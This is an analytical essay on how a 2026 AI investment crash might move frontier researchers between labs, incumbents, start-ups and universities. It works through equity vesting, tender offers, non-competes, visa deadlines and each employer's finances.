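It is harder to say whether the change would last. Independent inventors relied on local bankers and wealthy neighbours, and often nobody replaced these backers when they disappeared. Venture capital firms invest in many places at once, so funding for new labs could return sooner, as it did for language models in 2023. But the Depression's effects lasted so long partly because technology was already shifting in favour of large firms. The rising cost of training frontier models also favours large firms, so a crash might do lasting harm to small labs even if investors returned within a few years.

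Universities would probably hire fewer frontier researchers than they did after the dot-com crash. Kearns estimated that his group of 15 at AT&T cost a little over $2 million a year, including equipment and travel. A university could support the same people fairly easily, since much of their work relied more on ideas than on machines. Today, a frontier researcher who became a professor would have to give up most of their experimental compute, though some might accept this to work on theory or smaller models.

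## What stops researchers from moving when a downturn comes?

An independent inventor in the 1930s who lost an investor could join a local company as soon as one offered a job. An AI researcher who wants to leave a struggling employer today may have to give up millions of dollars in shares, sit out a waiting period or find a new visa sponsor within weeks. These obstacles affect some researchers much more than others, so they influence both how many people move and where they go.

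### Shares that researchers lose by leaving

AI researchers' shares usually *vest*, or become theirs, over four years. Most start-ups also set a *cliff*, an initial period in which nothing vests. *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the first quarter of the shares vests after a year.

Suppose a researcher holds $8 million of shares that will vest evenly over four years. A rival firm offers the same salary plus $1 million a year in cash, but no shares. Then the share price of the researcher's firm falls by 75%.

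| | Before the fall | After the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Unvested shares | $8 million | $2 million |
| Shares that vest each year if the researcher stays | $2 million | $0.5 million |
| Extra cash each year from the rival | $1 million | $1 million |
| Better choice | Stay, by $1 million a year | Leave, by $0.5 million a year |

Leaving becomes the better choice once the shares have lost more than half their value (1 − (4 × $1 million) ÷ $8 million). The researcher might still stay after a 75% fall if they expect a quick recovery, because their payout depends on the price when the shares vest.

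A crash weakens the hold of unvested equity most at the firms whose shares fall furthest. If the same researcher worked for an incumbent whose shares had dropped by only 25%, $1.5 million would still vest each year, and the rival's offer would not be enough. The rival also needs the cash to hire. So if the labs lose much more of their value than the incumbents, equity gives researchers a reason to move from labs to incumbents. If the incumbents' shares fall just as far, their researchers become easier to hire too.

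Employees' shares can lose a larger fraction of their value than the company does. Investors in a private company have a right to get their money back first, called a *liquidation preference*, which usually applies when the company is sold as well as when it closes. Suppose investors have put $10 billion into a lab worth $40 billion. After a 75% fall, a buyer would pay $10 billion, all of which would go to the investors. The researcher would get nothing instead of the remaining $2 million. Investors normally give up this preference when a company lists on a stock exchange, so it mainly matters at private labs.

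Stock options, which let an employee buy shares at a fixed price, can also become worthless while the shares still have value. An option to buy at $40 is worth using when the shares trade at $100, but not at $25.

An employer can restore the researcher's incentive to stay with a *retention grant*, extra shares that vest over the following years. To bring the researcher's holding back to $8 million after the fall, the firm would have to grant $6 million of shares at the new price, three times as many as the researcher already had. Issuing those shares reduces every other shareholder's stake, so a firm could do it for a few frontier researchers but hardly for its whole staff. A cash-rich incumbent could pay a bonus instead.

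Money doesn't always decide the matter, of course. Llama's authors kept leaving Meta in 2023 while its share price was rising.

### Selling shares before a crash

Many people at the leading labs are already worried about a crash. In August 2026, financial advisers to staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and similar companies said that clients asked in nearly every meeting what would happen to their money if AI was a bubble (*AI bubble fears hit OpenAI, Anthropic employees*, The News International, 2026). Nicholas Garcia of Compound Planning thought only about 5% of his clients were panic sellers, while a much larger group planned to sell when their shares reached particular prices. At Tidemark Financial Partners, about half the clients wanted less of their money in technology, and the other half were preparing to buy more if prices crashed. People who consult a financial adviser are probably more worried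 or richer than their colleagues.

Staff at a private company usually can't sell their shares freely. They wait for a *tender offer*, in which the company arranges for investors to buy vested shares at a set price. OpenAI's $6.6 billion tender offer in October 2025 was the largest on record. More than 600 current and former employees took part, and about 75 sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to Augment's *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (2026). Anthropic completed a tender offer in April 2026. By June, staff at the two labs had cashed out $14 billion, according to Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026).

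Employees who can't sell their shares after resigning have a reason to stay, even when all the shares have vested. OpenAI once decided who could take part in its tender offers. In June 2024 it promised current and former staff the same limit, according to a CNBC report carried by Newsio (2024). But in a sale to SoftBank that December, current staff could sell up to $10 million each, while OpenAI assured former staff of only $2 million, as Fortune (2024) reported. SoftBank had agreed to buy $1.6 billion of the $2 billion of stock on offer, so some of it might have gone unsold even in a boom, and in a crash there might be no tender offers at all.

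OpenAI's staff could not expect a stock market listing to let them sell their shares soon. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called a listing "ill-advised" in September 2026 (Randall, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*). Andrew Ho, a researcher, left OpenAI after eight months because he had decided that AI labs were overvalued, but he still holds $700,000 of its equity. He told Roytburg that he was "just stuck" (2026, *'I'm just stuck'*).

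Under a 12-month cliff, Ho would have left with no shares. OpenAI cut its cliff to six months in April 2025 and told staff that December that it was ending the cliff, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). OpenAI wanted new employees to take risks without fear of losing their jobs before they had any shares, as Nusca (2025) reported in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*. Elon Musk's xAI also shortened its cliff in 2025. In a downturn, a shorter cliff, or none, makes a lab less risky to join, but it also lets a recent recruit leave without losing the first few months' shares.

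Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, so its staff no longer need tender offers to sell their shares. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) puts the average holding of its 5,300 employees at about $44 million at the offer price of $83 a share, though very large early holdings raise that average. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day, and can sell another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results. Between those dates, sale restrictions end for four other blocks of insiders' shares, *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (MarketWatch, 2026) reports.

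Huxiu's *IPO暴富之后，ANT员工居然不花钱？* (2026), citing Business Insider, reports that after the first two selling periods, most ordinary employees have to sell through plans they set up in advance, and many must wait 60 days before their first sale. The legal minimum is 30 days. Share prices can change a lot in that time. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, fell to $73.85 six days later and closed at $106.45 on 30 November.

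These limits don't require anyone to keep working at Anthropic, as vesting does. Former employees were among the people who could sell on the first day. But if a crash came before early 2027, most of the staff's wealth would still be in Anthropic shares. Pau notes in *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* that employees of the chipmaker Cerebras who kept their stock after the company listed in 2026 lost money when the price fell sharply within six months.

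Selling vested shares changes what a researcher can afford to do next, though it doesn't affect the comparison in the table, because nobody can sell unvested ones. Someone with $20 million in other investments can turn down an incumbent's offer, work on a new company without a salary or take a university post. In *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, Palazzolo raised the possibility that staff would leave on the day of the listing. The more stock employees sell before a crash, the more of them could afford to scatter. Those who had sold little would be more likely to need a well-paid job.

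### Non-competes in California and the United Kingdom

California voids almost all non-competes, so a Google researcher in Mountain View can resign and start at Anthropic immediately. Since 2024, state law has voided these clauses even if the employee signed them outside California. The main exception covers people who sell a business, so a founder who sells a start-up to a larger firm may still have to accept a non-compete.

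Non-compete agreements can stop Google DeepMind researchers in London from joining a competitor for up to a year. Former employees told Business Insider that people who worked on Google's Gemini models often had six-month non-competes and that senior researchers could have year-long ones, as TechSpot reported. Some spend this time on *garden leave*, receiving full pay but doing no work. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft AI, wrote in March 2025 that desperate DeepMind staff contacted him every week to ask how to get round their notice periods and non-competes. According to heise's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year*, he told people not to sign such contracts. Google called its terms standard market practice. De Freitas worked for a competitor that might have wanted to hire these people, so he was hardly neutral, but the former employees'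 accounts support his.

British courts enforce a non-compete only if it protects a legitimate business interest and is reasonable in length, scope and area, according to Ward Hadaway's *Restrictive covenants and reform*. No statute regulates these clauses, so an employee can't be sure whether one is valid without going to court. The government worries that many people obey clauses that a court wouldn't enforce. A researcher who gets a job offer during a downturn might well prefer not to challenge the clause in court.

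UK law on non-compete clauses may change. A Conservative government announced a three-month limit on the clauses in May 2023 but had not introduced it by the July 2024 general election, according to Lewis Silkin's *Options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025). In November 2025, the Labour government put forward four options: a limit on length, a complete ban, a ban for people below a certain salary, or a salary-based ban with a three-month limit for everyone else. The Competition and Markets Authority backed the last option in February 2026 (CMA, 2026). It didn't support a complete ban because non-competes may sometimes encourage innovation in highly paid jobs, according to Hausfeld's *Rethinking non-compete clauses*. A company might spend more on research if its staff can't take the results straight to a rival. Any of these reforms would need an act of Parliament,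 and the government set no timetable, according to Blake Morgan's *Non-compete clauses in employment contracts under review*.

A ban on non-compete clauses for lower earners would do little for DeepMind's researchers. Global Workplace Insider's *Government consults on major reform of non-compete clauses* (2025) gives £125,140 a year as one suggested threshold, and senior AI researchers usually earn more. A three-month limit on the clauses would help them much more, but the law firm Slaughter and May has pointed out that employers could still delay a move with long notice periods and garden leave. The firm also advises employers to check that their share schemes let them stop vesting on the day an employee gives notice.

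Garden leave can therefore be expensive, even on full salary. In the earlier example, after the 75% fall, the researcher would receive $2 million in shares over four years by staying, or $4 million in extra cash by joining the rival at once. A year of garden leave without vesting would reduce the extra cash to $3 million, so the gain from leaving would fall from $2 million to $1 million.

In a crash, these contracts would at first keep researchers at DeepMind, and so at Alphabet, an incumbent. They would also make it harder for start-ups to hire those who left, because a start-up with ten months of cash can't wait a year for its chief scientist, whereas Microsoft can. But a non-compete only rules out competitors, so a researcher who didn't want to wait could go to a university or a company in another industry, which would count as scattering. Researchers would also have to wait before founding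 a rival lab. Researchers in California face no such delay, and Babina's study of industry slumps found that extra start-ups appeared mainly in states that seldom enforce non-competes.

### Sixty days to find a visa sponsor

The H-1B is a US visa for skilled workers, and technology companies are its biggest users. An employer has to sponsor it, and it lasts three years and can be extended for three more, according to JURIST's *US appeals court continues ban on $100K fee for H-1B visas* (2026). When the job ends, the holder has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, switch to a different immigration status or leave the country. The period is shorter if the holder's permission to stay runs out first.

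Severance pay generally doesn't extend the 60-day deadline, which runs from the end of employment. Someone with 16 weeks of severance, the minimum at Meta in 2022, would have 112 days of pay but only 60 days to find a sponsor.

The new employer must file a petition within those 60 days. Before it can file, the Department of Labor has to certify the terms of the job, which takes about seven working days. If interviews and negotiations take six weeks, little more than a week remains to prepare the petition. The employee can start work once the employer has filed it.

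A large company with its own immigration lawyers can routinely meet this timetable. A young start-up may never have sponsored anyone, and one that needs to raise money before it can make an offer will probably be too late. Large companies can also move a researcher to an office in London or Zurich if the US deadline passes. Short deadlines therefore favour large companies, as long as they are hiring. If they are not, more people will have to leave the country or go back to university.

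The deadline matters most to AI workers whom employers are in no hurry to hire, and much less to a frontier researcher who receives three offers in the first week.

Evidence from the 2022–2023 layoffs is thin. Kirthiga Reddy, in a 2023 column for The Information, wrote that people whose immigration status depended on their jobs suffered extra fear and disruption. She also thought that laid-off staff might be more open to start-ups now that large technology companies no longer seemed stable. Both could be true, because someone with a green card and five months' pay has time to try a start-up, while a colleague on an H-1B may have to take the first suitable job. It is unclear how many of the AI researchers laid off in those years held work visas.

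### The lottery and the $100,000 fee

People who already hold an H-1B through a company don't usually have to enter the visa lottery again when they change employers, but new graduates have to enter it. Congress allows 65,000 new visas a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees from US universities, and applications regularly exceed the limit.

The government used to choose H-1B applications at random. In December 2025 it published a rule that gives better odds to higher-paid jobs, according to Morgan Lewis' *Year-End Immigration Alerts* (2025). An application at the highest of four wage levels gets four entries in the draw, and one at the lowest gets one. The levels depend on wages, not shares, so a start-up that offers a modest salary and a large stake in the company has worse odds of getting its candidate than an employer that pays well in cash. Greenberg Traurig's *H-1B program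 update* warned that opponents might challenge the rule in court.

Universities and many non-profit research organisations are exempt from the annual limit. A new PhD who is not selected in the lottery can still take a university research post, so the lottery also moves some young researchers into universities. Those who later want to move to a company usually have to enter the lottery.

In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on certain new H-1B petitions for workers outside the United States. A court in Washington upheld the fee that December, but a federal court in Massachusetts ruled in June 2026 that it was an unlawful tax, according to Mondaq's *Federal court vacates $100,000 H-1B fee*. National Law Review's *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government’s Appeal Proceeds* (2026) reported that on 24 July an appeals court refused to reinstate the fee while the government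 appealed, which left it unenforceable. The original order was due to expire after a year unless the president extended it.

Even when it applied, the fee made little difference to most laid-off researchers, because they were already in the country. The American Institute of Physics notes that officials also exempted students and visitors who switched to an H-1B from inside the United States. The fee mainly made it harder to recruit from abroad. If the $100,000 fee returned, it would be a small cost for a company that pays a researcher millions, but a serious one for a start-up with ten employees.

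### Founding a company on a work visa

A laid-off H-1B holder who would rather start a company has the same 60 days to set it up, show that it can pay the going wage for the founder's job, and have it file the petition. Since January 2025, US rules have explicitly let people obtain the visa through a company they control, but the first approval lasts no more than 18 months instead of three years. The founder would therefore need money almost immediately, and again before many investors had seen results, which would be very hard in a crash.

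Someone who still has a job can take longer to prepare, but can't work for the new company in the evenings unless it files its own petition, because an H-1B covers work only for the employer that sponsored it.

Researchers with widely cited papers and prizes can also apply for the O-1 visa, which is for people of extraordinary ability and has no annual limit. It still requires a sponsor and takes time to prepare, so a researcher who expects to lose a job would do well to apply while still employed. A recent PhD with a few papers would probably not qualify, and would find it much easier to join an established company than to start a new one.

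## Which firms could keep hiring researchers through a crash in 2026?

Not every established company could keep hiring if investors lost interest in AI. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) treats OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the leading labs. Frontier researchers also work at Meta, young labs such as Murati's Thinking Machines Lab, and SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026. These employers get their money in very different ways.

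| Employer | Main source of money | Would it need new investment in a crash? |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia | Profits from established businesses | No |
| SpaceX's AI unit | Its parent company, which listed in June 2026 | Not directly, but it needs the parent's support |
| Anthropic | Customers, and the proceeds of its November 2026 listing | Probably not at once |
| OpenAI | Customers and private investors | Yes |
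| Thinking Machines and other young labs | Venture capital | Yes |

### Incumbents can afford researchers but may not want them

Each of the five incumbents in the table made more than $50 billion in profit in 2024, but they are also spending heavily. Google planned to spend $205 billion in 2026, according to a CNBC report quoted in The Week's *Google* (2026), and investors were examining such budgets closely.

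Researchers cost very little by comparison. The Economist's *The AI brain drain affecting big tech such as Meta*, published in mid-2024, put the number of star researchers at perhaps several hundred. Paying 200 of them $10 million a year each would cost $2 billion, about 1% of Google's planned spending. After a crash, Google could cut its data-centre budget by a third and still hire almost any researcher it wanted, although deep cuts would eventually leave them with less compute for experiments.

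An incumbent that can afford to hire researchers may still choose to cut jobs, as Meta did in 2025. That summer, it offered some researchers $100 million for one year or $300 million over four, according to Wired reporting summarised in *Meta cuts 600 AI roles months after reports of $100M+ offers* (Buntz, 2025). It also invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and made Scale's Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer. On 22 October, Wang announced that Meta would cut about 600 AI jobs.

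Roughly one in six people in Meta's Superintelligence Labs division lost their jobs, leaving just under 3,000. The cuts affected the fundamental research lab FAIR and teams that worked on AI products and infrastructure. Meta spared its newest group, TBD Lab, which trains the next generation of models, and kept hiring for it.

Meta was not short of money. Wang told staff that a smaller team could make decisions with fewer conversations, and insiders told CNBC that the division had become "bloated", with FAIR and the product teams competing for computing power. The Llama team had complained about similar competition two years earlier. Meta's latest models had also done badly, with Llama 4 ranking in the 80s and 90s on a popular public leaderboard for text.

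No one has published a count of where the 600 went. Some of them were surely accomplished researchers, since FAIR had built Meta's reputation in the field. The episode suggests that a rich company may protect the few dozen people working most closely on its next big model while it lays off other AI researchers.

### OpenAI is still looking for investors

OpenAI now expects to list its shares in the first half of 2027 rather than in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Meanwhile, it is asking private investors for up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors were less interested than it had expected. It had not completed the smaller round at the start of December.

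Accounts differ on why OpenAI delayed its IPO. The company was giving priority to safety, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). The data company PitchBook (2026) thinks the price mattered more. By its account, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had favoured a 2027 listing since October 2025, while Altman planned to list in September 2026. Then SpaceX's newly listed shares fell about a third from their peak, and OpenAI's managers chose to wait for a valuation of $1 trillion in 2027 rather than accept a lower one immediately.

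Both motives may have been real, but OpenAI's trouble with its private round fits PitchBook's explanation better. In the week of 19 November, Altman was still saying that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). His claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own experience, at least at the price it was asking.

### Anthropic has cash and very large bills

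Anthropic did go public, and its offering on 19 November raised $81.3 billion, the most in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The price of $83 a share valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share*). EconoTimes reported a day later that Anthropic had sold another 147 million shares under an option to meet extra demand. At the offer price, those shares would add about $12 billion, bringing the total to roughly $93 billion before fees.

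That is a large reserve, but Anthropic has committed to spend $518 billion on computing power over the next decade, and must pay most of it whether or not it uses the capacity, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). Spread evenly, that is about $52 billion a year, so the listing would pay for less than two years.

Customers will have to pay for the rest. Anthropic's revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in all of 2025 and $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026. It rose 144% in that quarter and another 47% in the third, according to Bloomberg figures in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026). That puts third-quarter revenue at about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year. At that rate, revenue would cover an average year of the computing commitments and leave $16 billion for everything else. If revenue fell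 by 25%, it would not cover even the computing. The calculation is crude because the payments probably won't be equal each year and revenue was still growing quickly.

Free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, is a better guide than reported losses to how long Anthropic's money would last. ABC News' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026) treats a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 as a sign of how much the company was spending, but Stan notes that much of the $104 billion loss over nine months came from a one-off charge. Before the listing, Anthropic had used $126.8 billion of capital and had yet to produce any free cash flow in total, according to PitchBook (2026). By one of PitchBook's measures, it was still in a better position than OpenAI, with 37 cents of annual revenue for each dollar of capital, compared with OpenAI's 16.

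If Anthropic needed to save money quickly, it could not easily cut its fixed computing bills, so it might have to consider spending less on salaries. But it would make little sense to dismiss the researchers who know how to use the computing power it was still paying for. Anthropic would probably cut other staff first, and could afford to recruit researchers selectively for a year or more.

### SpaceX had the money and lost the people

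SpaceX raised nearly $86 billion when it listed in June, including shares sold under a similar option (Primack (2026), in *Anthropic files for its IPO*). Its AI unit also sells computing capacity. SpaceX's prospectus records a contract to supply capacity for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, on the advisory blog capefearadvisors, counts this among Anthropic's purchases. If so, SpaceX would be receiving $15 billion a year from a competitor in AI models, and might lose that income if Anthropic got into difficulty.

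Despite SpaceX's money, more than 50 researchers and engineers who worked on xAI's Grok models left after SpaceX bought the company, according to The Information. Some resigned and others lost their jobs. All of xAI's founders except Musk have also left. Meta hired some of those who left, and so did Thinking Machines, which had far less money than SpaceX.

### Young labs struggled to keep people even in a boom

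Thinking Machines had lost several of its own senior people a few months earlier. Its first funding round had valued it at $12 billion, and by the end of 2025 it was reportedly discussing a new one at $50 billion. Yet cofounder Andrew Tulloch left for Meta late in 2025. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it had rehired two more cofounders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, along with Sam Schoenholz, an early team member. At least two other researchers were also leaving, including Lia Guy, who was going to OpenAI.

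Kahn and Goldman suggest several reasons why young labs may struggle to compete for researchers. These labs can promise large stakes to their first employees, but can't match the cash that Meta, Google and OpenAI pay. Shares in a young lab are also riskier. Google and Meta let some researchers turn shares into cash within months, and at the time OpenAI and Anthropic both expected to go public within a year or two. Young labs have more trouble getting chips too, because Nvidia gives priority to the customers who buy the most. A young lab has no customers to serve, so it can use most of its chips for research, but it may still have too few.

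A former OpenAI researcher in touch with staff at Thinking Machines told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had more to do with money than anything else, and that some people were getting "insane packages" to go back. The researcher also thought OpenAI might have wanted to damage its rival's fundraising, since investors dislike seeing founders leave. That motive is speculation, but losing well-known researchers could plausibly make it harder for a young lab to raise money, and therefore to keep its remaining researchers.

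Safe Superintelligence, the lab started by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had a similar problem. It raised $1 billion in 2024 and then lost its co-founder Daniel Gross to Meta. In June 2026, Nvidia took on the team of another start-up, Essential AI, in an acqui-hire. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* describes the deal as part of the expected consolidation of start-ups.

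### Google lost some of its best-known researchers

Researchers do not always go to the firm with the most money. Google had the most, yet two of its most famous researchers left within days of each other in June 2026. Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, went to OpenAI. Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to bring him and some of his colleagues back from Character.AI, a start-up he co-founded. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic.

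Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, also left in August, after 27 years at the company. The Week reports that he left to launch a start-up with several researchers. 万 (2026), in *年薪千万不如估值百亿，AI大神“看不上”大厂*, identifies it as Discovery Loop, which Dean founded with three Google colleagues to automate machine learning, science and engineering. 万 wrote on 6 August that Google planned to invest and supply cloud computing, and The Week wrote twelve days later that Alphabet had already invested in the first round.

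Dean's explanation was that any fundamental change at a large company has to overcome a lot of inertia. The New York Times attributed his departure to available venture funding and the chance to run his own company.

| Researchers | From | To | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Gross | Safe Superintelligence | Meta | 2025 |
| Andrew Tulloch | Thinking Machines | Meta | Late 2025 |
| Barret Zoph, Luke Metz, Sam Schoenholz, Lia Guy | Thinking Machines | OpenAI | January 2026 |
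| More than 50 researchers and engineers | SpaceX's AI unit | Meta, Thinking Machines and elsewhere | After February 2026 |
| Noam Shazeer | Google | OpenAI | June 2026 |
| John Jumper | Google | Anthropic | June 2026 |
| Ashish Vaswani and colleagues | Essential AI | Nvidia | June 2026 |
| Jeff Dean and three colleagues | Google | Discovery Loop | August 2026 |

OpenAI and Anthropic gained the most from these moves. Together they hired six of the people named, from both richer and poorer employers, though Zoph left OpenAI again in June. Reporters follow famous people, so the list doesn't cover what hundreds of less prominent researchers did. It does show that cash alone did not decide where the most sought-after researchers went.

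According to Axios, such people also consider access to computing power, a company's chances of leading the field, and whether they trust its leaders. Axios said in June that OpenAI and Anthropic could offer more financial upside than companies already on the stock market, because neither of the two had gone public yet. Anthropic no longer has that advantage, and OpenAI would lose most of it in a crash.

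Moves between Chinese companies have been just as mixed, according to 万. Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, left in March 2026 and soon had a start-up valued at $2 billion, before it had a product or a public name. But DeepSeek, which is much smaller than Alibaba, lost leading researchers to Tencent, Xiaomi and ByteDance. The report on its V4 model lists nearly 300 authors and shows ten of DeepSeek's core researchers as having left. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said a recent funding round had greatly reduced the risk of losing more, because staff now held a good number of share options. Those options would be worth much less in a crash.

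### Had AI talent been spreading out?

The Economist argued in 2024 that AI talent, which the technology giants had once hoarded, was becoming more distributed. Its best evidence came from Live Data Technologies, a firm that tracks job changes. From January 2019 to November 2022, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft together gained an average of 168 more AI workers a month than they lost, or about 7,900 in total. Over the next nine months they lost more than they gained. By mid-2024 their AI workforces were growing again, but more slowly than before.

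Those nine months began as Meta and Amazon were making their first large cuts, and they include Alphabet's layoffs and Meta's second round. The reversal may therefore reflect layoffs and hiring freezes as much as any lasting preference for smaller employers. Nvidia is not counted among the five giants, so a move there from Google counts as spreading out, even though Nvidia was already worth more than Apple. Nvidia was one of the most popular destinations for people who left the five giants. Only one in seven of those who left went to start-ups that had not yet announced what they were doing.

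The magazine also noted that all eight researchers who wrote the 2017 paper introducing the Transformer had left Google. Seven had founded companies and one had joined OpenAI. That example looks weaker two years later. Shazeer, who complained in 2023 of "too much brand risk in big companies", has since gone back to Google and then on to OpenAI, and Vaswani's team is at Nvidia. There were already signs of movement to large firms in 2024, when Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff only nine months after the start-up's large funding round.

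The Economist was right that the giants had lost their hold on the best people. Google's departures in 2026 fit its argument well, Dean's best of all. But most of the other moves ended at a handful of large employers, two of them labs founded since 2015. Researchers seem to have spread from the old giants to a slightly longer list of big companies, some by way of start-ups. The Economist's broader claim may still hold for AI workers in general, since one estimate it cites found about 20,000 Western companies hiring AI experts.

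### Investors grew more cautious in October and November 2026

All these moves took place while investors were eager to fund AI, but that has begun to change. In October, Axios reported that investors were "pulling back funding" and wanted evidence that AI would pay. David Lebovitz of JPMorgan said they had started to distinguish between different companies and between different ways of raising money. *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (Mathis, 2026) quotes both and mentions that the Australian data-centre company Firmus had retreated from a planned listing.

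At the end of the month, Alphabet lost well over half a trillion dollars in market value, the largest fall in its history, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Investors Are Getting Palpably Nervous About the AI Industry's Financial Situation*. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, had been falling for months. In November the Nasdaq fell about 4% in the days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a personal matter. His resignation is little evidence about AI's prospects, but it did nothing to calm investors.

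On the day Anthropic listed, the Nasdaq rose 1.5% soon after the market opened, but the main US indexes closed at seven-month lows because of worries about AI. Anthropic's shares still ended the day 17% above the offer price. Investors could evidently find $81 billion for a company they liked, even as they offered OpenAI less than it wanted. So far, they seem to be growing more selective rather than abandoning AI in general.

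Companies that borrow to build data centres would feel a further pullback first, as Firmus and CoreWeave already have. They employ few if any frontier researchers, but some labs depend on them for compute. Among the employers of frontier researchers, young labs without revenue would be hit first, starting with any that had to raise money in the next few months. OpenAI would probably be next. It has revenue and much better access to investors than a start-up, but a crash now would come in the middle of a funding round that it has already had to shrink.

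Anthropic could keep hiring for longer because it raised money by selling shares before any crash. SpaceX's AI unit is harder to predict, because SpaceX could fund it for years or decide that rockets are a better use of the money.

The incumbents would be hurt last, but they are more exposed than you would guess from their profits. Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 14%, and at the offer price each stake was worth more than $200 billion. A fall in Anthropic's share price would cost them no cash unless they had planned to sell, but a fall in its spending would reduce their revenue. Anthropic is one of their largest cloud customers, with a reported commitment of nearly $100 billion to Amazon's chips alone. Nvidia is the least protected of the five, since its sales depend on other companies' data-centre budgets, which a nervous incumbent would cut first.

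## Would a crash in AI funding concentrate researchers or scatter them?

The answer depends mainly on whether the incumbents keep their researchers. If only start-ups and labs lost people, the incumbents would end up with a larger share of researchers even if they hired very few. Researchers would scatter only if many left the incumbents too, through layoffs or by choice.

Several writers have predicted how an AI crash would change the industry, but they mostly discuss which companies would gain power rather than where researchers would work. Power could concentrate in a few companies even if researchers scattered, because a company can win a failed rival's customers without hiring its staff.

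### The case for concentration

Start-ups would probably lose funding first. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) notes that hundreds of millions of people enjoy chatbots such as ChatGPT but far fewer pay for an advanced version. If venture investors lost confidence, start-ups that sell to consumers could shrink.

Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, expects the technology giants to acquire struggling AI start-ups. In a column republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026), she writes that the AI boom has produced nearly 40,000 start-ups, many of them trying to solve the same problems. Only two or three can win each market, and some of the rest will look for a buyer. If confidence in AI falls, these start-ups could have to sell at low prices, and the giants would get both their technology and their people.

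Researchers who lost their jobs would have good reasons to accept offers from the largest technology companies. Job seekers tend to avoid risky employers in a downturn, and frontier researchers also need compute. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argues that the largest ones are rich enough to absorb short-term losses on AI. AI developers also depend on cloud services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The companies with spare compute might therefore be the ones that had rented it to the failing lab a researcher left.

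Railroads are the usual historical comparison. Spending on them peaked at nearly 5% of US GDP in the early 1870s, according to Fortune (2026), and a financial panic followed in 1873. By the early 1900s, seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track (Mihir Kshirsagar, *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*). Tom Wheeler warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a similar bust could let dominant AI firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. In *When the AI Bubble Bursts, Big Tech Will Be Scarier Than Ever* (2026), Grace Blakeley also expects power to concentrate and thinks the big companies are organised enough to benefit.

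The railroad comparison fits companies better than researchers. The buyer of a bankrupt railroad owned its track for decades, but researchers can leave their new employer after a year.

Incumbents have recently paid large sums for research teams. Olson lists Microsoft's $650 million deal with Inflection, Google's $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI and Google's $2.4 billion purchase of assets and talent from Windsurf, which made AI coding tools. The Federation of American Scientists explains that in such deals, the larger firm typically avoids merger review by hiring key staff and licensing the technology instead of buying the company. US competition authorities are investigating some of these deals.

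But these prices date from a boom, when buyers expected AI to make them a lot of money. In a crash they might offer far less, or nothing, as Amazon did when Argo AI needed rescuing. Merger rules would also matter less, since a rival can hire researchers one at a time from a lab that has shut down, without any deal.

### The case for scattering

The argument for concentration depends on the incumbents continuing to spend on AI. According to Fortune's article on the railroads, most investors until recently thought a bust like those of the nineteenth century was unlikely, because Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon were paying for much of the boom out of profits.

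That reassurance is weaker now, because the richest firms have started to raise outside money too. Anthony Rowley (2026) reports in *Where will investors go if or when the AI bubble pops?* that Google launched a record $85 billion share deal in June 2026 and that Meta was considering a stock offering worth tens of billions. Google could pay its researchers many times over without this money. But a company that sells shares to fund AI has to persuade shareholders that the spending is worthwhile, and after a crash they might insist on cuts.

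Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology critic, has the most developed account of what workers might do after losing their jobs in a crash. His *What Kind of Bubble is AI?* (2023) divides technology bubbles into those that leave something useful behind and those that leave nothing. In Pluralistic's *The AI that we'll have after AI* (2025), he writes that the fraud at Enron left nothing of value, but the telecoms company WorldCom left fibre-optic cable that people still use. After the dot-com crash, San Francisco had plenty of servers, empty offices and technical staff who needed work, and people drew on all three to build much of the later web.

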